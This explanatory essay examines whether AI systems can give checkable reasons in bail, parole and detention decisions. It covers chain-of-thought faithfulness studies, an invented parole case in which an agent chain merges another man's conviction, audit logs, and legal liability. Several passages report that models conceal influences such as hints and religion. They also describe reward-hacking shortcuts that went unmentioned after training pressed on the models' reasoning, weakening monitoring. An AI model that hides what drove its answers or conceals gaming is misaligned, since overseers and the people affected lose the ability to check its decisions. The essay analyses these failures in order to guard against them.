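| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The sixth hint, which reordered the options, changed too few answers for a useful comparison. The two lowest rates are the most worrying for decisions about liberty, because case files often contain similar statements. A file may record that last year's assessment rated a prisoner high risk, or that an experienced officer expects a migrant to abscond. A model could follow either statement but explain its answer by citing only the prisoner's conduct or the migrant's address.

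These percentages depend on how they are measured. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost double Anthropic's figure, and attributes the gap partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Classifying the same answers a different way raised Young's overall rate from about 70% to 83%. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also failed to reproduce the DeepSeek figure when it repeated the experiment on thirty models in 2026, and found that the rate depended heavily on which language model judged the reasoning.

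Redwood found that recent Claude models follow wrong hints less often than older ones, but more often than Anthropic's published reports had suggested. It also found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models follow wrong hints fairly often and rarely mention them. All thirty models were more likely to acknowledge a hint when it was wrong than when it was right. Many of the newest models also show users only a summary of their reasoning, so an authority that buys one may have no full record of the reasoning to keep or disclose.

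Where the full reasoning is available, it mentions the hint much more often than the final answer does. Using a rough keyword search, Young found references to it in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For one OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and zero. A caseworker who saves only the final recommendation would therefore lose most of the evidence about what influenced the recommendation.

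AI agents get most of their information through tools, and *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) found that all 15 models it tested acknowledged a preference less often when it came through a tool than when the user stated it. The models also acknowledged implied preferences less often than explicit ones.

### Is leaving something out the same as being wrong?

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which omit something that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite something that didn't. Hint experiments, which test whether a model mentions a hint that changed its answer, mainly detect incomplete explanations. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and no short explanation could list every influence.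 That is fair, but an explanation that omits the fact that reversed the result is not much use to the person affected by the decision.

Another complaint is that planted hints are artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used ordinary questions instead, asking models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Some models systematically answered yes to both or no to both, with a plausible argument each time. The rate reached 13% in one model, but was only 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned first. Both of these models did badly in Anthropic's experiment, so a poor result with planted hints doesn't mean a model's reasoning is usually false.

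Loan decisions are closer to bail decisions than quiz questions are. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) took job, loan and university applications, changed one feature at a time and looked for changes in the decision that the reasoning didn't explain. Two loan applications had identical finances, but one included a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other. The model didn't cite religion in its reasoning for either decision. It treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one application and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

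Across 2,500 applications, the model approved people from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. A sample of 100 such decisions would include about four extra approvals, each with a plausible reason, and a reviewer would be very unlikely to notice a pattern. An effect of the same size against minorities would be just as hard to see. If a model drafted bail recommendations, a reviewer who read only the reasons would have the same difficulty.

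There is also good evidence that models' explanations contain real information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They had 18 models answer questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, then asked other models to predict the answers for slightly different patients, with and without the explanation. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

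gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or about 33%. The models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also improved predictions more than explanations of the same answers by other, sometimes stronger, models. This suggests models have some information about themselves that an outsider lacks. But between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, were so misleading that every predictor got the next case wrong.

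*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) reports a later test, in which the gain for the standard models was 29.8% to 38.4%. The highest possible gain was 64% to 73%, because the models sometimes gave different answers to the same question. But when changing the facts changed the answer, the written reasoning made predictions of the models' answers 2 to 3 percentage points less accurate. Those are the cases that matter to a defence lawyer who wants to know which fact made the difference.

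METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* suggests treating written reasoning as a scratchpad that the model uses for hard problems, rather than as a story about its thinking. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, mainly wants to catch models that plan something harmful. Complicated plans may need a scratchpad, but recommending detention from a two-page file may not. The reasoning is still useful because it may show that the model misread a date or confused two people. A lawyer should treat it as a source of leads, but should not conclude that religion or an officer's opinion played no part just because the reasoning doesn't mention them.

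### What training does to written reasoning

Researchers are trying to train models to give better reasons, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that each method improves a particular measure of faithfulness and may not improve others. Training can also make a model's reasoning look better while its behaviour gets worse.

Training can make a model's written reasoning a less complete account of how it reached its answer. Google reported an example in October 2026, when it released Gemini 4 Argon. Models in training sometimes take shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes a test but doesn't work. In one small training run, not part of any released model, a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning too. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results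 from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a similar run without that pressure on the reasoning, so the penalty probably caused the drop.

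Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and the number rose by the same 26%, to 1,260. The shortcuts it didn't mention would rise from 112 to about 459, while those it mentioned would fall from 888 to about 801. Anyone who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would think the model had improved.

OpenAI researchers reported in *CoT Monitoring* (2025) that strong training pressure on models' reasoning led them to keep cheating without writing about it. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, present a similar effect as a reason why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

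A well-meaning supplier to the police could penalise a model for every mention of ethnicity in its reasoning. The model might then stop mentioning ethnicity but still be influenced by names or neighbourhoods, and police would not see that influence in its stated reasons. It is therefore worth asking any supplier whether it rewarded or penalised the content of the model's reasoning during training, and testing the model's decisions directly, as Arcuschin and colleagues did.

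OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) found that models were generally poor at shaping their reasoning on instruction, which makes deliberate concealment less likely. That may not last. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a commentary on a newer OpenAI model, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since written that the company's ability to rely on monitoring written reasoning is "progressively diminishing".

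### Human judges reconstruct their reasons too

Someone could object that courts have never had true accounts of why people decide as they do. In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the right, but nobody gave its position as a reason. The experiment closely resembles a hint experiment, with people in place of the model.

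Irrelevant numbers can sway lawyers too. In a 2006 study by Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack, German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before proposing a sentence for an imaginary shoplifter. Those who rolled a high number proposed about eight months on average, compared with about five for those who rolled a low one. None of them would have cited the dice as a reason in a judgment. If the law accepts lawyers' reasons despite this, it seems unfair to reject a model's reasons because they may leave out the true cause.

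People can question a judge. A judge inclined to detain the 22-year-old because of his arrests can say so at the hearing, and the young man's lawyer can reply that two of the arrests were another man's. Lawyers can also question officials, as they did at the hearings in Oregon, where an ICE officer's arrest record turned out to be false. A lawyer could question a language model for longer than a judge would allow, but each reply is newly generated text and may be no better than the model's first explanation at showing what caused the original answer.

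Judges are also bound, to a degree, by what they say. If a judge writes that a hospital visit excuses a missed hearing, lawyers will quote that sentence in the next case, and the judge will have to follow it or explain why the new case is different. A model's stated principle creates no such obligation. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue and gave a principle of not taking active measures as its reason. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, contrary to that principle.

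Finally, a higher court can overturn the decision. It asks whether the stated reasons justify the result in law, so it doesn't need to know what went on in the judge's head. If the reasons don't justify the result, it can overturn the decision even if the judge reported their thoughts perfectly. This is the best of the three replies because it explains why legal reasons are useful even when they are reconstructions. But many bail decisions no longer apply by the time anyone can appeal, and a prejudiced judge can write lawful reasons.

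All three replies depend on a person who will answer for the reasons. They work for an AI-assisted decision if the official has checked the facts, adopted the reasons and can defend them, but not if the official has pasted in a model's paragraph and can only repeat it when questioned.

A language model has one advantage over a judge, who can't decide the same case repeatedly with no memory of the earlier rounds. As long as the supplier still makes the same version available, a defence expert can have the model decide a case a hundred times this way, with the defendant's religion changed in half of the rounds.

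## Can a chain of AI agents produce reasons that people can check?

Rerunning a model a hundred times won't expose a mistake in the facts it receives. In a chain of AI agents, the model that drafts the reasons gets its facts from other agents, so it may repeat one agent's mistake in all hundred runs.

In an invented parole case, Michael Reed is serving a sentence for burglary, and the parole board's staff use six AI agents, one after another, to prepare advice on his release. His date of birth is 3 May 1988, which the prison's database stores as 03/05/1988. Another Michael Reed, born on 5 March 1988, has a conviction for wounding.

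| Step | Task | What the agent does in Reed's case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fetch records | Searches the criminal records for his name and retrieves two files |
| 2 | Match identity | Decides that 03/05/1988 and 05/03/1988 are one date in British and American formats, and merges the files |
| 3 | Extract convictions | Lists two burglaries and a wounding in 2015 |
| 4 | Summarise conduct | Reports one disciplinary finding in three years and a completed course |
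| 5 | Assess risk | Runs a points formula, which gives 3 points for Reed's own record and 4 for the wounding. A total of 6 or more is high. |
| 6 | Draft advice | Recommends refusal |

The board receives this:

> The board should refuse parole. Mr Reed has behaved well in prison, with one disciplinary finding in three years, and has completed a course on problem-solving. But he has a 2015 conviction for wounding and two convictions for burglary, and he has done no work on violence. His risk score is 7, which is high. Under the board's policy, a high-risk prisoner should normally complete a violence programme before release. An electronic tag would not be enough because it would not prevent violence.

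Most readers would find these reasons adequate. They credit Reed for good behaviour, apply a policy and address an alternative to refusal. A board member who checks the arithmetic and the policy will find both correct. Reed can say that he has never wounded anyone, but prisoners sometimes deny their convictions, and this conviction comes from an official file.

The trace for step 2 contains the following:

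- **Search:** Michael Reed, 03/05/1988
- **Results:** file 4471, born 03/05/1988, two burglaries; file 9026, born 05/03/1988, one wounding
- **Fingerprint references:** different in the two files
- **Agent's note:** "Same date, US format"
- **Output:** one list of three convictions

A lawyer who reads this could find the error in a minute. Without the wounding, Reed scores 3, so he isn't high-risk and the policy on violence programmes doesn't apply to him. If the trace had kept only the words "identity confirmed", the lawyer couldn't have found the error from it.

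Every agent after step 2 did its own task correctly with the material it received, so testing the risk formula separately would have found no fault. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, calls false information that spreads between agents or through the stages of a decision "cascading hallucinations". The error in Reed's case began as a bad inference from two genuine files, not an invention, but it spreads in the same way. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of a January 2026 report on agents, adds that false information in a system's memory can affect many later decisions. If Reed's chain saves the merged file, his next parole review will start from it.

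### How errors add up

Suppose each of the six steps is right 98% of the time, and a mistake at one step makes a mistake at another no more or less likely. The chance that all six are right is

0.98⁶ ≈ 0.886

so about 11% of recommendations contain at least one error. A board that decides 10,000 cases a year would see about 1,140 of them. Some of the errors would be harmless, such as a wrong date for a course.

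Real errors aren't independent. A badly scanned file may confuse several agents at once, particularly if they all use the same model. The share of cases with an error could be anywhere from 2%, if all the errors fall in the same cases, to 6 × 2% = 12%, if no two fall in the same case, so the 11% is close to the worst case. But when errors cluster, several agents may agree on the same false account, which makes it more convincing.

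Dependence between agents also weakens checks. Suppose the board adds a seventh agent that catches 90% of faulty recommendations. If it misses cases at random, the share of recommendations with an undetected error falls from 11.4% to about 1.1%. But if it uses the same model and reads the merged file, it may approve nearly every case like Reed's. A simple rule that stops the chain whenever two files have different fingerprint references would work much better in such cases, and it needs no language model.

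These errors are also more likely to affect prisoners with common names, such as David Jones or Mohammed Khan, because they have many more namesakes. An average error rate for step 2 would therefore understate the risk to them.

### What a trace must contain

Someone who wasn't involved in the case should be able to follow the advice back to its sources. For Reed, that requires at least the following:

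| Item in the trace | What Reed's lawyer could check with it |
|---|---|
| Source documents, with versions | What the two files contained on the day, even if someone has corrected them since |
| Prompts | Whether staff had instructed the agent to merge similar files or to refer doubtful matches to a person |
| Tool calls and results | What the agent searched for, and that the search returned two files |
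| Model version and settings | Whether the board had tested this version, and whether an expert can run it again |
| Discarded options | Whether any agent considered keeping the files apart or recommending release with conditions |
| Hand-offs | Whether step 3 received a warning that its list came from two files |
| Human edits | Whether staff removed a caveat or added a reason before the board saw the advice |

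*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends much the same list for developers of agents, including the plans an agent rejected and how the information it retrieved influenced its decisions. These two items are weaker evidence than the rest. Software outside the model can record a search and its results, but the explanation of why an agent rejected a plan usually comes from the model's written reasoning, which may leave out what influenced the decision.

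A trace should also identify who is responsible for each agent. In Reed's case, the prison might run step 1, the police step 2 and a private company the rest. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends giving every agent a unique identity that other systems can verify, and linking it to a person, a department or a supervising agent. The records should also show whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular user. Without these details, Reed's lawyer might learn that "the matching service" merged the files but not whom to ask about it. Under the Singapore Consensus, whoever operates the software that coordinates the agents is responsible for keeping their records coherent across organisations.

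The trace in this case contains another man's criminal record, which is a reason to be careful about disclosing it. Reed's lawyer needs the date of birth and the fingerprint reference to show that there are two men, but probably not the other man's address or the name of his victim.

### A source for every claim

Few board members will read a full trace. They could check the advice faster if each factual claim linked to the passage that supports it.

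IMDA describes a system that does part of this. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, built agents that answer security questionnaires from a client's policies and past answers. A second language model checks each answer against the evidence the agents retrieved and looks for unsupported claims. If an answer fails three times, the system stops working on it. The company found that its agents were relying on expired documents, so it labelled documents with versions and expiry dates and had ordinary software select the current ones.

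Reed's advice would pass such a check. The claim about the wounding would link to file 9026, which does record that a Michael Reed committed one. The link would have to show whom the document is about and what it contains, for instance by displaying the document's fingerprint reference beside Reed's own. Links also don't reveal omissions. If step 4 had left out a prison officer's report praising Reed, every remaining sentence could still link to a source that fully supports it.

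### Can an authority rewrite its own log?

The authority that made the mistake usually keeps the trace, so Reed's lawyer may wonder whether anyone has altered it. Developers can make alterations visible with a hash chain. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a piece of data, and changing even one letter of the data produces a different code. Each entry's hash also covers the previous hash:

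hash 2 = H(entry 2, hash 1)
hash 3 = H(entry 3, hash 2)

If someone later deletes the second file from entry 2, the stored hash for that entry will no longer match its contents. The person could hide this by recalculating that hash and all the later ones, so an outside body, such as a court or an inspectorate, needs to hold a copy of the latest hash for comparison. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes anchoring the records of tool-using agents to a blockchain, a public ledger that no single organisation can easily rewrite.

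A hash chain protects only what the log contains, so if the agent software never recorded a search, every hash will still be valid. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that the agent software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log revealed none of them, while a log kept outside the software revealed all 28.

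The criminal records database should therefore keep its own list of searches. If the agent's log has one search for Reed and the database's list has two, the lawyer can ask about the one missing from the log.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* also points out that it is easier to prove that an agent did something forbidden than to prove that it never did. One authentic entry can prove a breach if there is a complete record of what the agent had permission to do. To prove that there was no breach, the authority needs independent records that would have captured one. This favours Reed, who has to prove only one bad merge. It is much harder for an authority to assure a court that its agents never open sealed youth records.

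### What a replay can and cannot show

An expert with a good trace can run the case again. The points formula in step 5 should give the same score every time. The steps that use a language model may give different answers, because the model's output is partly random. Even with that randomness switched off, small differences in how the supplier's computers do the arithmetic can change an answer.

A replay can therefore show how the system tends to behave, but only the trace records what happened in the original run. If the expert gives the matching agent the original search results 100 times and it merges the files 30 times, the true rate of merging them is probably between about 21% and 39%. That is far too high for a tool that decides whose convictions belong to whom. If it had merged them only once, the authority might call Reed's case a freak result, but Reed would still have someone else's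 conviction on his file.

Replays are most useful for testing whether an error mattered. The expert can run steps 3 to 6 100 times with the merged file and 100 times with Reed's own. If the chain recommends release in 3 runs with the merged file and 95 with the correct one, the wounding conviction almost certainly changed the recommendation. Reed's lawyer can present that result without knowing how the model works.

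The expert has to use the stored search results, because the live database may have changed. If the police have since corrected the date format, a replay with live data will give the right result and make it look as if the original did too.

Suppliers also withdraw old models. Once Reed's version is gone, the expert can test only its successor, and a good result from the successor is no evidence about the model that handled his case. An authority can avoid this by using a model with downloadable weights and keeping a copy with the software and settings. If it rents a model, it can ask for a contract that guarantees access for as long as people can challenge the decisions. Without a saved copy or guaranteed access, people can examine only the trace once the model is withdrawn.

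### Finding the faulty step

Reed's chain has only six steps. An agent working on a longer task may take dozens or hundreds, and a lawyer can't compare every search with every result. Researchers are testing whether AI can find the mistake instead.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected logs from 127 multi-agent systems that had failed to answer real-world questions. They called a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, and where several mistakes qualified, they chose the earliest. In Reed's case, the decisive mistake is the merge at step 2. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the 184 failures in the benchmark, called Who&When, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The best automated method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time,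 while the best for identifying the step was right only 14.2% of the time.

AI models have improved a good deal since then. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on the same task. The models found the faulty step in 43% to 52% of the shorter traces, which average 9 steps, and in 25% to 39% of the longer ones, which average 29. Random guessing would succeed about 11% of the time on the shorter traces and 3% on the longer ones. The results for the longer traces are rough because the percentages imply that only 28 were tested, so one trace changes the score by almost four points.

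When AI agents fail, the step that looks worst is often not the one that caused the failure. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, give the example of an agent that clicks on the wrong link and then makes several conspicuous attempts to recover. A method that scores each step separately tends to identify one of these attempts as the error. Their method first scores each step for signs of error, then passes part of each score back to the earlier steps that the step drew on. With a fairly small model, it found the faulty step in 47.6% of the shorter Who&When traces and 34.5% of the longer ones. On two sets of traces from a newer benchmark, introduced in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), it found the faulty step in 35.7% and 23.2%.

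Other reported scores are higher but hard to compare. *ASCon* (2026) reports 63.9% for a specially trained model, on different test data. *StepFinder* (2026) found that a small specialised model beat language models on Who&When. However, when Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues ran StepFinder in their own set-up, it found only 15.9% of faulty steps in the shorter traces and 13.3% in the longer ones. A parole board should want results from parole cases before it trusts any of these methods.

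Better results may be possible, because some models' internal activity contains more information about the error than their answers do. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of several small models as they read the traces. For one model, the classifier found the faulty step in 48% of the shorter traces, while asking the model directly found it in 14% at best. But this method requires access to the model's internals, which a defence expert may not get.

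Going from 14% to around 50% in a year and a half is fast progress. A tool that is wrong about half the time can still help a lawyer decide where to look first, as long as nobody treats its answer as a finding. It would be less useful to an authority that wants to certify a chain as sound.

A more basic problem for Reed is that these benchmarks contain only runs that researchers already know have failed, while the advice in his case looks like a success. The later steps contain no error messages or failed attempts that would raise suspicion, so someone has to suspect that the conviction is wrong before anyone would trace the error. Showing Reed the list of convictions before the board decides offers the best chance of this, because he is the person most likely to notice one that isn't his.

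### Reviewing the whole process

The trace shows what happened to Reed, but not why the board let an agent merge criminal records without a staff member approving the match, or how many other prisoners have a namesake's conviction in their files.

In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) proposed a broader kind of record to answer such questions. They took the idea, which they call reviewability, from English administrative law. In judicial review, judges ask whether the official considered the relevant information, ignored the irrelevant and made the decision personally instead of delegating it. Cobbe and colleagues argue that if the authority keeps suitable records of the whole process, courts can review most automated decisions in the same way, without an explanation of how the model works.

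They divide the process into four stages, to which the parole example adds some specific questions:

- **Commissioning:** Why did the board want the chain, what risks did it identify, and what did the contract require of the supplier?
- **Model building:** What data did the developers use, and did they test the matching agent on people with the same name?
- **Decision-making:** What did the agents and staff actually do in this case, and what happened to Reed afterwards?
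- **Investigation:** Has anyone audited the chain, and what did the board disclose about it?

Cobbe and colleagues insist on records of what people and systems actually did, because this may differ from the official procedure. For example, a manual that requires staff to approve every match is no evidence that anyone approved Reed's match.

They also warn against recording everything, because too much material can hide the important parts, intentionally or not, and storing sensitive data can itself cause harm. The records should be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people likely to need them. This is good advice for a chain whose steps the developers fixed in advance, but it is harder to follow when an agent chooses its own steps, since nobody can know in advance which ones will matter. IMDA suggests giving agents a set procedure where possible, which also makes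 the records easier to plan.

Reviewability suits Reed's complaint very well. Another man's conviction is irrelevant to Reed's parole, and under *E v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004), a court in England and Wales can quash a decision that rests on a clear and important mistake of fact. Reed could therefore win without expert evidence about language models.

It helps less when the facts are right but the prisoner thinks the model gave too little weight to good behaviour. Cobbe and colleagues accept that even good records may not explain a process fully. English courts usually let the decision-maker decide how much weight to give each factor, so a judge might not examine this complaint even if a person had written the advice. But courts defer on the assumption that the decision-maker did the weighing. If the board simply adopted the draft, the prisoner could argue that nobody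 with the legal power to decide had weighed the factors.

### What the law requires authorities to log

The EU's AI Act will require some logging for high-risk systems, which would normally include a tool that assesses a prisoner's risk of reoffending. Under Article 12, the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works. Article 19 requires the provider to keep any logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 places the same duty on the organisation using the system. Other laws can change this period. For most decisions about liberty, these duties start in December 2027, or later for some older systems.

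Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a watchlist. These logs must record the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. This would be a decent start for Reed, whose case also depends on a false match. But a parole chain isn't a biometric system, so only the article's general wording applies, and a provider might decide that this wording doesn't cover prompts or discarded options.

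Six months is also short. If the board refuses parole and next considers Reed a year later, the logs may be gone by the time he finds out about the wounding conviction. The retention period has to suit the system's purpose, so his lawyer could argue that a parole tool's logs should be kept for longer, ideally until the time for any challenge has passed. Each organisation has to keep only the logs it controls, so the prison, the police and the company could all comply without anyone holding the complete trace.

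The UK has no equivalent law on logging by agents, and the ICO's January report is expressly not guidance, according to a law firm's summary, Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*. But the report does say that organisations remain responsible for what their agents do with personal data. It also says that splitting a task among several specialised agents may make the results more accurate, but can make it much harder to see what data the system is using and where it makes decisions. The ICO doubts whether organisations will be able to monitor a growing number of agents effectively.

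The ICO's draft guidance on automated decisions, published for consultation in March 2026, gives more detail about human reviewers than about logs. *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, explains that a reviewer must consider every decision while it can still be changed, and that occasional spot checks don't count as meaningful human involvement. Organisations should also keep clear records of how and when the reviewer took part. These records would show who approved Reed's advice, but not that two files had been merged.

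More may follow, as in October the ICO asked for evidence about agents by 20 November. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) lists logging among the subjects. The answers will feed into a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. The ICO's Richard Nevinson has already warned that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

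Singapore's framework is voluntary but gives the most practical detail. IMDA advises organisations to monitor what users ask of agents, which tools the agents call and how the model reasons, and to make sure nobody can delete the record of a failure. It also suggests tracking how long human reviewers take and how often they reject or change what an agent proposes.

But IMDA lets organisations decide what to log according to their own aims. A company that wants to fix faults quickly may keep only error messages, which would leave no record of Reed's chain because it produced none. A parole board that adopted the framework would need to make the prisoner's ability to challenge the advice one of its aims.

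### Which reasons a chain can give

With the records described above, a chain of agents can already give an account of its sources that people can check. Reed's lawyer can see which documents each agent received, what it took from them and what it passed on. The records don't prove that a particular document influenced the advice, but the expert can test that by removing the document and running the chain again.

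The chain can also identify the rule it applied. This is most reliable when ordinary software applies the rule, as with the points formula, because anyone can repeat the calculation. When a language model applies a written policy, the trace shows that the policy was in its instructions, and a reader can check whether the result complies with it. But the reader can't be sure the model reached the result by following the policy.

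Nobody can yet guarantee a true account of why a language model weighed the evidence as it did. Suppose the board corrects Reed's file and his score falls to 3, but the new draft still recommends refusal. The stated reason is that a psychologist's comment about his "limited insight" outweighs three years of good behaviour. His lawyer can use the trace to find the comment, and replays might show that deleting it changes the advice in 60 runs out of 100. That would be good evidence that the comment affects the model's advice, but it wouldn't establish whether the stated reason is the real one, or why one remark should count for more than three years of good behaviour.

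The board could put the weights into a formula, which would make them visible, but someone would have to defend them. Or it could have the agents set out the facts, with sources and the arguments on each side, and make no recommendation. The choice and order of the facts would still influence the board, and the members would have to spend more time on each case. But they would weigh the facts and arguments themselves, and Reed could ask them about it at his hearing.

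## When does relying on an AI recommendation breach a duty of care?

If another man's conviction had kept Michael Reed in prison, he might want compensation as well as a new hearing. In England and Wales, he would probably think first of suing for negligence. To win, he would have to prove four things:

- **Duty:** the authority owed him a duty of care.
- **Breach:** it took less care than a reasonable authority would have taken.
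- **Causation:** with proper care, he would probably have gone free sooner.
- **Damage:** he suffered a kind of harm that the law compensates.

The Court of Appeal considered a similar mix-up in *W v Home Office* (1997). An asylum seeker said that officials had kept him in detention because they had put someone else's answers to a questionnaire about Liberia on his file. The court rejected the claim without a trial. It held that officials owed him no duty of care when they gathered information and decided whether to detain him, however careless the filing had been.

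### Why there is often no duty

The leading case on police negligence is *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire* (2018). Officers tried to arrest a suspected drug dealer on a busy street in Huddersfield, and in the struggle the men fell on Elizabeth Robinson, a 76-year-old passer-by. The UK Supreme Court held that the police owed her a duty of care and had breached it. Lord Reed explained that the police have no general immunity from negligence claims. Like anyone else, they must take care not to injure people by what they do, but they usually don't have to protect people from harm that others cause. So if a risk tool wrongly rates a violent man as low risk and the police leave him alone, his victim will find it hard to sue them.

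*Robinson* seems to help a person arrested because of a false match, since the arrest is something the police do. But it also requires courts to start from existing decisions, and those on suspects are discouraging for claimants. In *Calveley* (1989), the House of Lords held that investigators owe a suspect no duty to investigate carefully. In *Elguzouli-Daf* (1995), the Court of Appeal held that the Crown Prosecution Service owed no duty to two men who had spent 22 and 85 days in custody before it dropped their cases. The judges feared that the threat of lawsuits would make prosecutors defensive.

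In *Hill v. Hamilton-Wentworth* (2007), Canada's Supreme Court held that police owe suspects a duty to investigate as a reasonable officer would. It still ruled against Jason Hill, who had spent more than 20 months in jail for a robbery he didn't commit. Hill was Indigenous, and police had put his photograph in a line-up with photographs of 11 white men. The court judged this by the standards of 1995, when there were no uniform rules for line-ups. An officer who relied on a facial recognition match before anyone had written rules for it could use the same defence.

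### Detention can be unlawful without carelessness

False imprisonment is usually a better claim than negligence in England and Wales. The claimant need only prove that the authority detained them, and the authority must then prove that it had legal power to do so. In *Evans (No 2)* (2000), a prison governor calculated a woman's release date by a method the courts had approved. The courts then changed their interpretation of the law, which meant she had spent 59 days too long in prison. The House of Lords upheld an award of £5,000, although the governor had done nothing wrong. A prison would likewise be liable if it held someone too long because its software got the release date wrong, even if it had chosen the software with great care.

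*Lumba*, the case about the Home Office's secret detention policy, extends this to errors in how officials decide. Detention is unlawful if the official made a public-law error that was relevant to the decision to detain, such as applying an unpublished policy that contradicts the published one. A migrant detained because of another person's record could argue that this was such an error, and wouldn't have to show that anyone had chosen or used the tool carelessly. But if the Home Office would have detained the migrant anyway, the award may be only £1, as in *Lumba*.

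An AI error doesn't make every detention unlawful, because the legal powers differ:

| Decision | Effect of an AI error in England and Wales |
|---|---|
| Police arrest without a warrant | The arrest is lawful if the officer had reasonable grounds for suspicion and for thinking an arrest necessary, even if the suspect is innocent. |
| Immigration detention | The detention is unlawful if the error was a public-law error relevant to the decision. |
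| Remand or sentence | The court's order normally authorises the detention until a court sets it aside. |
| Refusal of parole | The original sentence normally still authorises the detention. |

In *Hough* (2001), the Court of Appeal held that an entry on the Police National Computer can give an officer reasonable grounds for an arrest, unless something calls for further inquiry. A court might treat a face match differently, because it is calculated from a picture, whereas a police record usually contains something an officer found out.

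The last row of the table weighs against Reed, but he might do better under the Human Rights Act. In *Faulkner* (2013), the Supreme Court awarded £6,500 to a prisoner who would have gone free about ten months earlier if the authorities hadn't delayed his parole hearing, though it held that the delay was not false imprisonment. Data protection law also allows compensation, including for distress, when a public body breaches its duty to keep personal data accurate.

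### Jason Killinger and the city of Reno

In the United States, people who say that local police violated their constitutional rights usually sue under a federal statute, Section 1983. (It doesn't cover federal agents such as ICE officers, so someone they wrongly arrest would normally sue the federal government under a different statute.) Plaintiffs suing under Section 1983 must show more than carelessness. For a false arrest, they must show that the officer had no probable cause.

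In September 2023, a casino in Reno, Nevada, stopped Jason Killinger, a UPS driver, because its face recognition system had matched him to a man banned for sleeping there. Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability* reports that police officer Richard Jager said on his body camera that the software had reported a "100% match". Killinger says he offered several identity documents, a pay stub and his vehicle registration, and that Jager accused him of getting a fake licence from a friend at the motor vehicle department. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that Jager phoned a sergeant, who told him to make the arrest so that fingerprints could establish Killinger's identity. The fingerprints showed that Killinger was not the banned man.

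According to Killinger's amended complaint, Jager testified in January 2026 that such an arrest needed corroboration and that there had been none. Judge Miranda Du still ruled in March that Jager had qualified immunity for the arrest, but claims of excessive force, malicious prosecution and fabricated evidence continue. Du also let Killinger add the city as a defendant, and cities can't claim qualified immunity. In Osorio's case in Kentucky, the judge denied the detective qualified immunity, at least for now.

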